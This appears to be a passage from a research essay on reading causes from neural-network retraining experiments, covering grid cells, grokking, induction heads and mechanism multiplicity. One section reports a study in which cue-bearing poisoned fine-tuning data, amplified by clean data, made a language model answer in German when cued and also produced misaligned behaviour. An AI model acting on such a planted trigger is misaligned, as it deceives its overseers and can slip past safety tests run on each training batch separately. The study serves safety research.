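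The small proportion of networks with grid cells depends on which settings the survey included, so it doesn't measure how strongly path integration promotes them. Schaeffer and colleagues focused on settings close to ones that had already worked, and a broader search might have found an even smaller proportion. The comparison between target outputs is more informative because it shows that training a network to track position is not enough to produce grid cells across these setups.

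Sorscher and colleagues' own experiments also show an interaction. They trained three architectures, one of which did no path integration, and varied both the target output and whether the network could use negative values. The two groups' results fit together as follows:

| Target output | Negative values allowed | Negative values ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Simple bumps | Square grids (Sorscher and colleagues), no grids (Schaeffer and colleagues) | No grids (Schaeffer and colleagues) |
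| Bumps with a surround | Irregular patterns (Sorscher and colleagues) | Hexagonal grids (Sorscher and colleagues) |

Sorscher and colleagues explain the hexagonal grids mathematically. A surround gives the target output a preferred spacing, so the network can represent it efficiently with waves of about that spacing. Many combinations of these waves would work, but ruling out negative values favours sets of three waves at equal angles, which form a hexagonal lattice. A target of simple bumps has no such preferred spacing. On this account, the hexagonal pattern depends on the surround and the ban on negative values together, so it can't be divided into a share due to each.

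Sorscher and colleagues also published a reply to the survey. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) say the reply makes three claims: that the theory already contained the survey's results, that grids are robust to changes in the width of the bumps, and that simple bumps can produce grids too. They answer the second claim by saying that the reply tested only widths from 11 to 13 cm, while their survey covered 8 to 20 cm. When they repeated the wider test in networks with 4,096 units instead of 1,024, the grids were still sensitive to width.

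Schaeffer and colleagues found that the new grids came from a more complicated architecture trained with heavy *dropout*, which turns off random units during training. Reducing the dropout or changing the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, made the grids disappear without harming the network's ability to track position. Simple bumps can therefore produce square lattices, but only in combination with several other choices.

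Path integration isn't necessary for a grid pattern either. One of Sorscher and colleagues' three architectures developed hexagonal grids without any velocity signal. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports grid-like units in a network that had no memory and navigated by vision. Their grids were hexagonal only when the learning rate was low and the size of the *gradients*, the signals that determine how the weights change, was strictly limited. At higher learning rates, four-sided grids began to appear.

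In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026), who build such theories themselves, review this dispute and argue that path integration matters for how the grids align. Real grid cells come in groups called *modules*, whose members have the same lattice shifted to different positions. Models that only encode position can produce hexagonal grids, but some of the lattices are rotated by about 30 degrees relative to others. Adding path integration lines them up. Path integration may therefore help explain why the patterns within a module match, even if it is unnecessary for a hexagonal pattern.

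The review concludes that networks robustly learn grid cells when they have to path integrate, encode position well and satisfy biological constraints such as low, nonnegative activity, but that the exact set of necessary constraints remains unclear. Later work by the critics gives this some support, since Schaeffer and others trained networks that developed several matching modules using path integration and a different set of objectives. Dorrell and Whittington do not think sensitivity to settings rules out the explanation, because the brain could use the settings that work. They are more troubled that simple bumps describe real place cells better than bumps with a surround do.

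One of the journal's reviewers objected that researchers have used these models both to identify what grid cells do and to find settings that produce them. Adjusting the settings until grid cells appear makes their appearance weaker evidence about their function. Dorrell and Whittington replied that sensitivity to settings only limits the range in which a theory is correct. That is a fair defence of a claim about networks within that range, but not of the claim that grid cells emerge in a generic network. Dorrell and Whittington also agreed with the reviewers that they had overstated the experimental evidence that grid cells serve path integration.

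### Weight decay and delayed learning

In *grokking*, a network fits its training examples perfectly long before it does well on new ones. *Weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, often seems to cause grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer learning to add numbers as on a clock face did not grok without some form of regularisation, the family of techniques that includes weight decay. But Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, observed grokking without any regularisation in a two-layer network that learned a polynomial.

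*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for the difference between setups. Once a classifier has fitted its training examples, it can keep reducing its error just by making its outputs larger. Eventually the computer's limited precision rounds away the remaining error, and learning stops before the network has found the general rule. Weight decay can prevent this by keeping the weights small. When the researchers replaced the function that turns outputs into probabilities with one less prone to rounding errors, networks grokked without weight decay. Whether a network needs weight decay to grok may therefore depend on how the probabilities are calculated.

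A factor's effect also depends on its strength. In Sorscher and colleagues' navigation networks, more weight decay improved position tracking outside the training arena, but beyond a certain strength the networks failed to learn the task.

### Clean data that strengthens the effect of bad data

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding harmless examples to bad ones can strengthen the effect of the bad ones. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on bad examples from a source that tended to answer in German. These examples contained no German, but they all shared a cue that was missing from the harmless data. Neither kind of data had any effect alone. With the largest amount of harmless data added to the bad examples, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the cue was present, and never when it was absent.

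Removing either kind of data from this mixture would eliminate the German answers, so each seems to account for 100 per cent of the effect. The same number of updates on the bad examples alone produced no German, so extra training doesn't explain the result. In the bad examples, the cue always occurs with the same kind of task, so the model can associate the trait with the task instead of the cue. Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples of that task, without the cue or the trait, favour the association with the cue. Replacing these clean examples with general instructions eliminated the effect in this experiment.

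Clarke and colleagues found a similar pattern with misaligned behaviour, though the increase was smaller. A safety test that trains a model on one batch of data by itself could therefore miss the effect the batch would have in a larger training set.

### Another architecture or a larger model

A retraining contrast measures the effect of a factor in one background, b. The effect may differ in another background, b′, because the factor interacts with something that has changed. Training with more seeds makes the estimate for b more precise but gives no information about that interaction. In the opening table, a team that always trains without B would correctly find that A adds 5 points in its setup, and a team that always trains with B would correctly find that A adds 75, but neither estimate would be close to correct for the other team's setup.

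The German experiments show that a factor necessary in one training setup may not be necessary in another. Qwen3-8B needed the clean data to learn the trait in the main experiment, but Gemma-3-4b-it learned it from bad examples alone when there were enough of them. The learning rule also mattered. When Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma with plain gradient descent instead of their usual, more elaborate rule, it never answered in German in response to the cue.

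Repeating a contrast in other setups gives better evidence. Sorscher and colleagues' finding about surrounds and negative values held in three quite different architectures, and Schaeffer and colleagues' finding about width held in networks with four times as many units, which makes both findings more convincing. The most useful setups to add are those that vary something likely to interact with the factor. For weight decay, Prieto and colleagues' explanation suggests testing different ways of calculating probabilities before, say, a different order of the training examples.

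Researchers who can't afford to repeat a contrast in a very large model can run it at several smaller sizes and look for a trend. A trend may still break down outside the range they tested. Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best way to represent position under different requirements. One of these was whether the objective is linear, which means that it keeps rewarding a network for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. With few neurons, they found:

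| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells that fire at several scattered places | Several modules of grid cells |

When there were more neurons than positions to distinguish, all four combinations produced place cells. If trained networks follow the same pattern, researchers who test only small networks could find that path integration always affects which kind of cell appears, even though it makes no difference in a larger network.

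## Training causes and the mechanisms they produce

A retraining contrast relates what goes into training to what the finished network does, and leaves out everything in between. Grass in the training photographs is a *distal cause* of the cow classifier's failure on seaside photographs, meaning a cause in the training history that acts through the weights it leaves behind. The *proximal mechanism* is the computation in the finished network that produces the behaviour, perhaps in its grass-detecting units. Even good evidence for both doesn't show that the grass caused the failure through those units.

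### What the final weights screen off

Training affects behaviour through a chain:

training factor → final weights → behaviour

Suppose that, by an astronomically unlikely accident, a random number generator produced exactly the weights of the trained cow classifier. The accidental network would never have seen a photograph, but it would give the same answers as the trained one. Once we know the final weights and the input, knowing more about the training doesn't help us predict the output:

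P(behaviour | weights, input, training) = P(behaviour | weights, input)

Philosophers and statisticians say that the weights *screen off* the training from the behaviour. Glymour, Spirtes and Scheines (1991) give the general rule in *Causal inference* that if A causes C only through a set of variables B, then A and C are statistically independent once we hold B fixed. This does not hold if A also affects C by another route. For example, if a chatbot can search the documents it trained on, those documents also affect its answers while people are using it, so the weights no longer screen them off.

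A single mechanism is only part of what the weights contain, so training may still help predict a network's behaviour once we know whether it has that mechanism. Suppose, though, that a team trains 100 classifiers on photographs with grass and 100 on photographs without it, and finds a grass-detecting circuit in 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. In both groups, networks with the circuit fail on 80 per cent of beach photographs and networks without it fail on 5 per cent. The average failure rates are 72.5 per cent for the group trained with grass and 12.5 per cent for the group trained without it. This 60-point difference disappears when the team compares only networks that have the circuit.

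If a difference remained among those networks, it would suggest that grass also has an effect through something else in the weights. It wouldn't prove this, because the ten networks that developed the circuit without grass may be unusual in other ways.

A training factor is still a cause even if the final weights screen it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* describes a theory on which a cause must raise the probability of its effect, and nothing earlier or simultaneous may screen it off. A falling barometer doesn't count as a cause of storms on this theory, because an earlier drop in air pressure accounts for both. The final weights come after the training factor, so they don't rule it out as a cause.

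The weights explain why the classifier labels a cow on a beach as a camel, and the training explains why it has those weights. A team that knows only the mechanism could disable the grass-detecting units in this network, but couldn't predict whether the next network will develop them too.

### Birds and thermostats

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr drew a similar distinction, which *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) describes and criticises. A *proximate cause* is an immediate, mechanical influence on a trait, such as the effect of day length on a hormone in a bird's brain. An *ultimate cause* is historical and explains why an animal has one trait rather than another, often by natural selection. In Mayr's example of bird migration, the proximate question is how birds time their journeys and find their way, and the ultimate question is what advantage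 migration gave their ancestors. He thought biologists had had many pointless arguments because they treated answers to the two questions as rivals.

The comparison between training and natural selection has limits. Selection acts on populations over generations, whereas training adjusts a single network, so it is more like an animal's growth and learning, which Mayr classed as proximate causes. An ultimate explanation also usually includes what a trait was good for, but training can leave a network with features that never helped it.

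Laland and colleagues mainly object that Mayr's distinction assumes causes run in one direction. That assumption holds for migration, since migrating birds don't change the seasons, but peacocks' tails and peahens' preferences shape each other. Training on a fixed set of photographs is like migration, because the network doesn't change the photographs. In reinforcement learning, however, a model produces answers and training rewards the good ones, so the model's present mechanisms help determine what it trains on later. A circuit can therefore be both a proximal mechanism for the model's current answers and a distal cause of its later weights.

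The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes fits single responses better. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske (2004) describes a *triggering cause* as one that comes just before an effect, and *structuring causes* as those that make the trigger have that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of a thermostat. A drop in temperature triggers the heater, but the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine because somebody wired it that way. Similarly, a photograph of a cow on a beach triggers the classifier's mistake, and training arranged the network so that such photographs have this effect.

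The term "structuring cause" is somewhat ambiguous. Dretske's example of hardware and programming would make the weights a structuring cause, while Ludwig's example of the person who did the wiring corresponds to training. The thermostat example is also misleading in one way, because an electrician deliberately connects one device to another, whereas training adjusts all the weights together and nobody chooses which units will detect grass.

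### Does a mechanism need a history?

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, thinks researchers who look only at finished networks are likely to believe false stories about them. In her 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, she gives the example of Europeans who once saw the bird that raises a cuckoo's chick as a gracious host. Knowing how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved makes it easier to see that the cuckoo is tricking the host.

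Saphra argues that finished networks also contain features that seem to serve a purpose but don't. Some may be *vestigial*, like the human tailbone, because they had a use early in training and later lost it. Others may be side effects that never had a use. Disabling a feature doesn't always show whether it serves a purpose, because this puts the network in a state that never occurred during training. The network may then behave erratically even if the feature wasn't part of its main strategy. Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on several *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved during training.

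Biderman, Saphra and colleagues make the same case in their 2026 position paper. They describe models as snapshots of a changing process, citing the example of selective neurons, which respond mainly to one class of input. Researchers once hoped these neurons would help them understand how networks work, but later found that the neurons harm performance. A study of training then explained that networks have them because they are left over from an early stage. Biderman and colleagues also note that some popular interpretation methods give plausible results even on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

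The opposing case starts from screening off, the idea that everything about how a network works now is present in the finished network, so its training history adds nothing to an explanation of how it works. Mueller describes a neural network as a complete causal graph, which fully explains how any valid input becomes an output. On this view, the accidental cow classifier has the same mechanism as the trained one without any of its history. Ludwig uses a similar thought experiment against Dretske's view that explaining people's actions by their beliefs involves their learning histories. If we were convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what they did by their reasons. Laland and colleagues acknowledge that biologists can work out the physiology of migration without knowing which selection pressures favoured it.

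These arguments show that a mechanism can exist and work without any particular history, but not that researchers can reliably identify it from the finished network, which Saphra doubts. She accepts that some simple claims, such as that certain neurons respond to a certain feature, don't require knowing how the network was trained. She also accepts that causal claims need interventions as well as observations of training. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how far to trust tests on finished networks.

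Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, point out that disabling a component of a finished network can show whether the network needs it at test time, but not whether the network needed it in order to learn. Claims about what the network needed in order to learn require evidence from training. A circuit could be necessary during training, as scaffolding is when building a stone arch, even if disabling it in the finished network has no effect.

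### When two causal claims don't form a chain

Evidence that a training factor F caused a mechanism M, and that M produces a property P, does not establish that F caused P through M.

M may be a *by-product* that F creates alongside P. Evolutionary biologists call such traits spandrels, and the human chin is possibly one. If F produces M and P separately, networks with M will tend to have P, and the team may take this as evidence that M produces P. Disabling M might seem to confirm this even if it is false, because, as Chen and colleagues warn, a vestigial mechanism can remain so entangled with the rest of the network that the network can't easily recover from losing it.

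Even when both links are real, the final effect may not depend on the first cause. Mueller retells an example from Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder didn't save the hiker, who would have lived if it had never moved. This kind of dependence is not *transitive*, meaning that it doesn't always carry through a chain of causes.

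The same thing could happen in training. Suppose a language model learns to discount unreliable sources because some of its training documents give the wrong opening year for a bridge. The model answers with the right year, and disabling the discounting makes it give the wrong one. The false documents caused the discounting, which produces the right answer, but a model trained without those documents would also have given the right year.

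Some philosophers hold that causation is always transitive, even if counterfactual dependence isn't. A retraining team doesn't need to settle that dispute, because it wants to know whether removing F would change P.

Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee that the dependence carries over. M must lie on every causal path from F to P, and some setting of F must produce each state that M can take. The bridge example fails the first condition because the false documents also affect the answer directly, by teaching the wrong year. Except in cases like the searching chatbot, the complete set of weights lies on every path from training to behaviour, but a single circuit rarely does.

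To test whether F works through M, a team can change F while blocking M throughout training. This takes four kinds of run. The percentages below are invented and give the share of networks that have P:

| Training | If M is a by-product | If F works through M |
|---|---|---|
| With F, M free to develop | 80% | 80% |
| With F, M blocked | 78% | 22% |
| Without F, M free to develop | 20% | 20% |
| Without F, M blocked | 19% | 18% |

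When M is free to develop, F adds 60 points in both columns. Blocking M reduces this gain to 59 points in the first column and 4 in the second. The team also has to check that F makes M stronger or more common. If M were just as strong and common without F, the second column would show only that F's effect depends on M being present, not that F produces the effect by changing M.

The design also needs a control that interferes with training about as much as removing M does but leaves M intact. If the network compensates for the loss of M, P will survive and M will look like a by-product, even if M produces P in ordinary networks.

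### Induction heads and in-context learning

A transformer contains *attention heads*, components that bring in information from other tokens in the text. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the model has just read "Harry" again, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely. Heads in earlier layers record, at each token, which token came before. The induction head finds a token whose record matches the current token, a step called *prefix matching*, and then copies that token.

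In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that many induction heads form within a short stretch of training, just as the model's errors drop sharply and its in-context learning improves. They suggested that these heads drive a wide range of in-context learning. Biderman and colleagues count this work as a success for the study of training, though they say later results complicated the link between induction heads and in-context learning.

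Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the suggestion by retraining. They separated *extractive* tasks, whose answers are in the prompt, from *abstractive* ones, where the model has to supply something new. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the model should continue with "Cairo", which an induction head can't copy because it isn't in the prompt.

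To discourage copying, they changed the *loss*, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. They left out every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. In "a black cat chased a black dog", the second "black" doesn't count towards the loss, because "a black" has occurred before. "Dog" does count, because "black dog" is new. In symbols, the mask covers the token x at position j if, for some earlier position i,

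(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ).

Şahin and colleagues trained models with about a billion weights from scratch on 41.7 billion tokens, with and without a mask covering 31.7 per cent of the tokens. A model trained with the mask still reads the masked tokens, but training doesn't correct its predictions of them.

As a control, the researchers trained a third model with the same number of tokens masked at random. They then gave the models a random sequence of tokens followed by most of the same sequence again, and asked for the next token:

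| Model after 5,000 steps | Copying accuracy | Loss on test text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random mask | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Copying mask | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Copying therefore fell because of which tokens the mask covered, not how many. But the mask removes only the reward for copying correctly, and copying wrongly is still penalized. At "dog", an induction head would have wrongly predicted "cat", and that mistake still counts towards the loss. So training with the mask discourages copying, which fits the finding that the masked model became worse at continuing repeated passages of ordinary text as training went on.

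The mask also affected the attention heads. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that it gives to the token it should copy. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80 per cent, and such heads appeared suddenly. In the masked model only one head did, and prefix matching developed gradually. Of the ten highest-scoring heads in each model, six in the masked model lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

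Abstractive tasks survived:

| Task | Ordinary model | Copying mask |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 34 abstractive tasks, usual prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Naming a country's capital, usual prompts | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Putting a verb into the past tense, usual prompts | 55.3% | 78.2% |

For the second row, Şahin and colleagues kept the right answer out of the examples because some tasks have so few possible answers that a model can score by copying. Matching musicians to instruments, for example, has only four, so the right one often appears in the examples. The ordinary model got 23.9 per cent on this task with the usual prompts and 0 per cent when the examples excluded the right answer. But the stricter test favours a model that avoids repetition, since repeating an answer from the examples is always wrong. The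 results on capitals and past tenses are more convincing, because answers in those tasks seldom repeat and the masked model still did better.

These results also help explain why the original suggestion looked right. Researchers had tracked in-context learning partly by measuring how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure jumps in the ordinary model as induction heads appear, but gets worse in the masked model, even though that model can still do the abstractive tasks. When Şahin and colleagues measured only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model showed no jump either. The measure had mostly tracked copying, so it was bound to rise when induction heads appeared.

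In this setup, the reward for repeating earlier text caused the sudden appearance of strong induction heads, but the model could learn abstractive tasks without that reward. Induction heads may still contribute to those tasks, because one strong head remained and might be enough. Copying also seems to have partly recovered. By the end of training, the masked model's copying accuracy was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. If the ordinary model stayed near 94 per cent, the masked model's accuracy had risen from 13 to about 32 per cent.

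The result was less clear with a stricter mask, which also covered near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space in front, and removed 52.5 per cent of tokens from the loss. Copying fell by 89 per cent, but average accuracy on abstractive tasks with the usual prompts also fell, to 10.9 per cent, although translation into English improved from 4.3 to 7.9 per cent. Abstractive learning may need some of what supports copying, or the mask may have removed other useful training. Near-repeats resemble the parallel structures whose corruption damaged in-context learning in GPT-2. A random mask of the same size would help to distinguish between these explanations.

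The main comparison also uses only one seed per condition. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs with other seeds, on different hardware and with a different number format. The ordinary models had 8 and 9 strong heads, and the masked ones had 1 and 2. A pair of models with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends. These runs support the direction of the effects more than their exact sizes.

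It is hard to block a mechanism while training still rewards what it does. Before settling on the mask, Şahin and colleagues tried to block the heads directly. They penalised prefix matching on the training text, and the scores fell, but the model learned to copy anyway by reading the information from a neighbouring token. Anyone who checked only the scores would have thought the penalty had worked. They also tried resetting any head whose score passed 30 per cent, and a smaller model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual.

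The original suggestion about induction heads came from watching a model develop, as Saphra recommends, but weakening that suggestion required an intervention. Two things can appear at the same time in training, or occur together in a finished network, without one causing the other.

### An attention pattern that grammar partly depends on

Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied parallel structures, suppressed another mechanism while training BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and did find harm. In normal training, some of BERT's attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as the adjective and noun in "ugly nests". This mechanism, called *syntactic attention structure*, appears abruptly, and soon afterwards the model gets better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

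The researchers added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative one encourages it. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences, only one of which is acceptable, and counted how often the model preferred that one. The figures are averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

| Training | Grammar score | Loss |
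|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.74 | 1.77 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 0.67 | 2.02 |
| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Pattern encouraged throughout | 0.74 | 2.39 |

Guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary models scored 0.24 above that, and models without the pattern kept 0.17 of this advantage, or about 70 per cent. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is necessary for grammatical abilities is therefore too strong. They themselves say that the model eventually represents some of these abilities in other ways. The fall of 0.07 is only about twice its standard error, so its true size is uncertain.

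The brief suppression results show that the model doesn't need the pattern in the first 3,000 steps. After longer suppression, the pattern no longer appeared abruptly, even once the researchers removed the penalty. Encouraging the pattern throughout training didn't improve the model's grammar and made it worse at predicting hidden words.

Across ordinary runs with different seeds, the strength of the pattern didn't correlate with the model's abilities, so a comparison of only finished networks might have suggested that the pattern was a by-product. Suppressing it with a penalty during training gives better evidence that it matters, though the penalty may also have kept heads from attending to words they needed for other reasons. Penalising attention between the same number of unrelated words would help rule this out.

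Şahin and colleagues changed what training rewarded, which weakened the heads. Chen and colleagues changed the mechanism but not the text, so their experiment doesn't show which features of the text produce the pattern. Neither experiment used the full four-run design. A team could use it to test whether word order in the training text leads to grammatical ability through this pattern, by training models on normal and scrambled sentences, each with and without the penalty.

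## When different mechanisms produce the same property

The language model that Şahin and colleagues trained with a copying mask lost most of its strong induction heads, but it could still name capital cities and form past tenses. It may have done these tasks the way an ordinary model does or found another way. We can't tell which from the scores alone, because these abilities may be *multiply realizable*, meaning that different mechanisms can produce them. Philosophers have argued about this idea since the 1960s, mainly as it applies to minds and brains, and their central disagreement also arises in retraining experiments.

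### Putnam's octopus

Hilary Putnam was attacking the theory that every psychological state is a brain state, so that pain, for example, is one particular physical state. The University of Notre Dame's *Putnam on identity theory* quotes the key passage. If a mammal and an octopus share even one psychological state, but a different physical state goes with it in each, the theory collapses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

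1. Distinct kinds of physical state can realize at least some kinds of mental state.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, then that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974, adding that we can't rescue the theory by identifying a mental kind with a long list of unrelated physical states joined by "or".

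Many critics doubt the first premise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* mentions the objection that if all examples of memory are similar, they may share some physical property. It also lists philosophers who question whether multiple realizability is as widespread as others have assumed. Two of them, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, argued in 1999 that the supposed cases depend on describing minds in less detail than brains. For example, humans and octopuses both feel pain if "pain" means any state that makes an animal avoid injury. If we also specify how long the pain lasts and what relieves it, they may not share that state. Bechtel and Mundale cited the way neuroscientists map brains as evidence, but a 2009 reply, *Neuroscience and multiple realization*, disputes that evidence.

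McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, suggest that neural networks are the most plausible man-made examples of multiple realizability so far. They accept one conclusion that people draw from it, that a psychological state is not identical to any particular mechanism. They reject another, that researchers can therefore study the mind without looking at mechanisms. Chess is the same game whether it is played with plastic pieces or with coconuts on a beach. But someone working out the rules by watching could notice that the plastic pieces in the front row all look alike, which suggests that they all move alike. Similarly, examining a network's circuits can reveal that what looked like one ability is two.

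### Different histories and different mechanisms

Suppose the cow team changes the architecture and retrains its classifier, and the grass gap stays at 30 points. The team then converts the photographs to greyscale and repeats the test. The gap is 29 points for the old network but 4 for the new one. The old network was probably detecting the texture of grass, and the new one its colour. This invented example shows how a property can stay the same after retraining while the mechanism changes.

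People often confuse this with the fact that different training histories can lead to the same property. The two facts undermine different inferences:

| Fact | Example | Inference that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Different training histories can produce one property | A network may learn to rely on grass from its photographs or inherit the reliance from an older network's weights | "The property survived without the factor, so the factor played no part in the original network" |
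| Different mechanisms can produce one property | A network may detect grass by texture or by colour | "The property survived, so the network still works in the same way" |

Networks with different histories can have the same mechanism. For example, the classifier whose weights came from a random number generator had a mechanism identical to the trained one's. Mechanisms can also differ when the histories are similar, as can happen when networks are trained on the same data with different seeds.

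A network can keep a property after losing a mechanism that produced it. A retrained classifier with no texture detectors, for example, may still rely on grass. A retraining contrast that measures only behaviour therefore supports no claim about the mechanism until the team has examined the mechanism in both arms. Examining only the original network would show which mechanism it had, but not whether retraining removed it.

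### Two ways to add on a clock

Adding hours on a clock is an example of modular addition, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do this on a clock with 59 positions. Many of the networks represented each number *a* as a point on a circle:

Eₐ = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59

Here k is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers around the circle. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to add *a* and *b* from there. The *Clock* algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates together. The *Pizza* algorithm averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. The algorithms give each possible answer *c* these scores:

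Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when *c* is correct, but the Pizza score shrinks as *a* and *b* get further apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the extra factor in the Pizza score is 1 when the numbers are equal, 0.71 when they are three hours apart and 0 when they are six hours apart. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the circle, so a network can't use the midpoint to tell those sums apart. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k. One Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when the researchers left it only one circle, 91.4 per cent with three and 100 per cent with all six.

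To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues varied how much of its learned attention a network could use. A network that could use none of it gave every token equal weight. Networks with little learned attention tended to use Pizza, while those with a lot tended to use Clock. Wider networks needed more learned attention to end up using Clock. All the networks got every test sum right, so comparing only their accuracy would not have shown that attention had any effect.

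Two later papers, which share several authors, question whether these are really different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of one more abstract procedure, which resembles a theorem about remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the network, each circle narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and several circles together pick out the right one. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search program, which can follow the same strategy however it stores its list.

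Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures, including the two that Zhong and colleagues had linked to Clock and Pizza. They grouped the neurons that used the same k and examined the shape formed by each group's inputs. The Clock algorithm should give a circle and the Pizza algorithm a disc. The two architectures linked to Clock and Pizza both mostly gave discs, and so did a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock.

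This is strong evidence that the two architectures process the numbers similarly in that layer, but not that they are alike in every respect. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score depended on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean less dependence. Their example Pizza network had a value of 0.17 and their example Clock network 0.85. In both kinds of network, the score may depend on the distance, but to different degrees, much as face-deprived networks had face-selective channels that were only weakly selective.

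### Ten runs of one recipe

The mechanism can vary even when only the seed changes. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. One task was to continue sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to", where the answer is "Anna". To find the attention heads that carried the answer, they replaced the output of some heads with the output those heads produced on a similar sentence whose answer was the other name. If the model then preferred the other name on more than 90 per cent of prompts, they counted those heads as sufficient.

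All ten models were 91 to 99 per cent accurate. The smallest sufficient set was one head in two models, two heads in four and three heads in three. In the remaining model, no pair was enough, and the smallest set the search found had five heads. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4 per cent of prompts in one model and 23.6 per cent in another.

Of the 45 pairs of these models, 35 differ in the size of the smallest set found. So if someone trained one network with a factor and one without it, and found one head in the first and three in the second, they would have little evidence that the factor caused the difference. An experiment that compares mechanisms needs several seeds in each arm, even if accuracy barely varies between seeds.

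The mechanism also changed during the run that He and colleagues followed most closely. After step 20,000 the model's accuracy never dropped below 94 per cent. But its best single head, which had carried the answer on 93 per cent of prompts at its peak, did so on only 29 per cent when training finished. The two arms of a retraining experiment may therefore differ in mechanism simply because the team stopped them at different points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar possibility for brains, a more radical kind of multiple realizability in which one nervous system realizes the same mental state through different physical states at different times.

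### Better copying with fewer induction heads

An experiment on copying shows how a common mechanism can become scarcer while the behaviour improves. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a component to a transformer that points to an earlier position in the text and copies the token there. The model combines this with its ordinary prediction:

p(next token) = (1 − λ) × p(ordinary) + λ × p(copy)

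The model sets λ at each step, so it learns when to copy. Godey and Artzi trained models of up to 1.7 billion weights with and without the component, using the same training settings. They tested copying on repeated random sequences, as Şahin and colleagues had, and counted any attention head with a prefix-matching score above 30 per cent as an induction head.

The models with the new component copied better than the ordinary ones, even though they had only 4 induction heads on a test of 128 tokens, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. With 2,048 tokens, the standard transformer's average loss on the repeated half was 13.8, worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary equal probability. The same transformer with the new component predicted the repeated half almost perfectly.

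In Şahin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, induction heads and copying declined together. So we can't infer from a fall in the number of induction heads alone whether a model has become worse at copying. Godey and Artzi suggest that the new component takes over work that ordinary models spread across many heads. If so, whether the copying mechanism has disappeared depends on how we define it, because the model has fewer induction heads but still has a mechanism that selects an earlier token and copies it. Disabling the component in the trained model would help show how much of the copying now depends on it.

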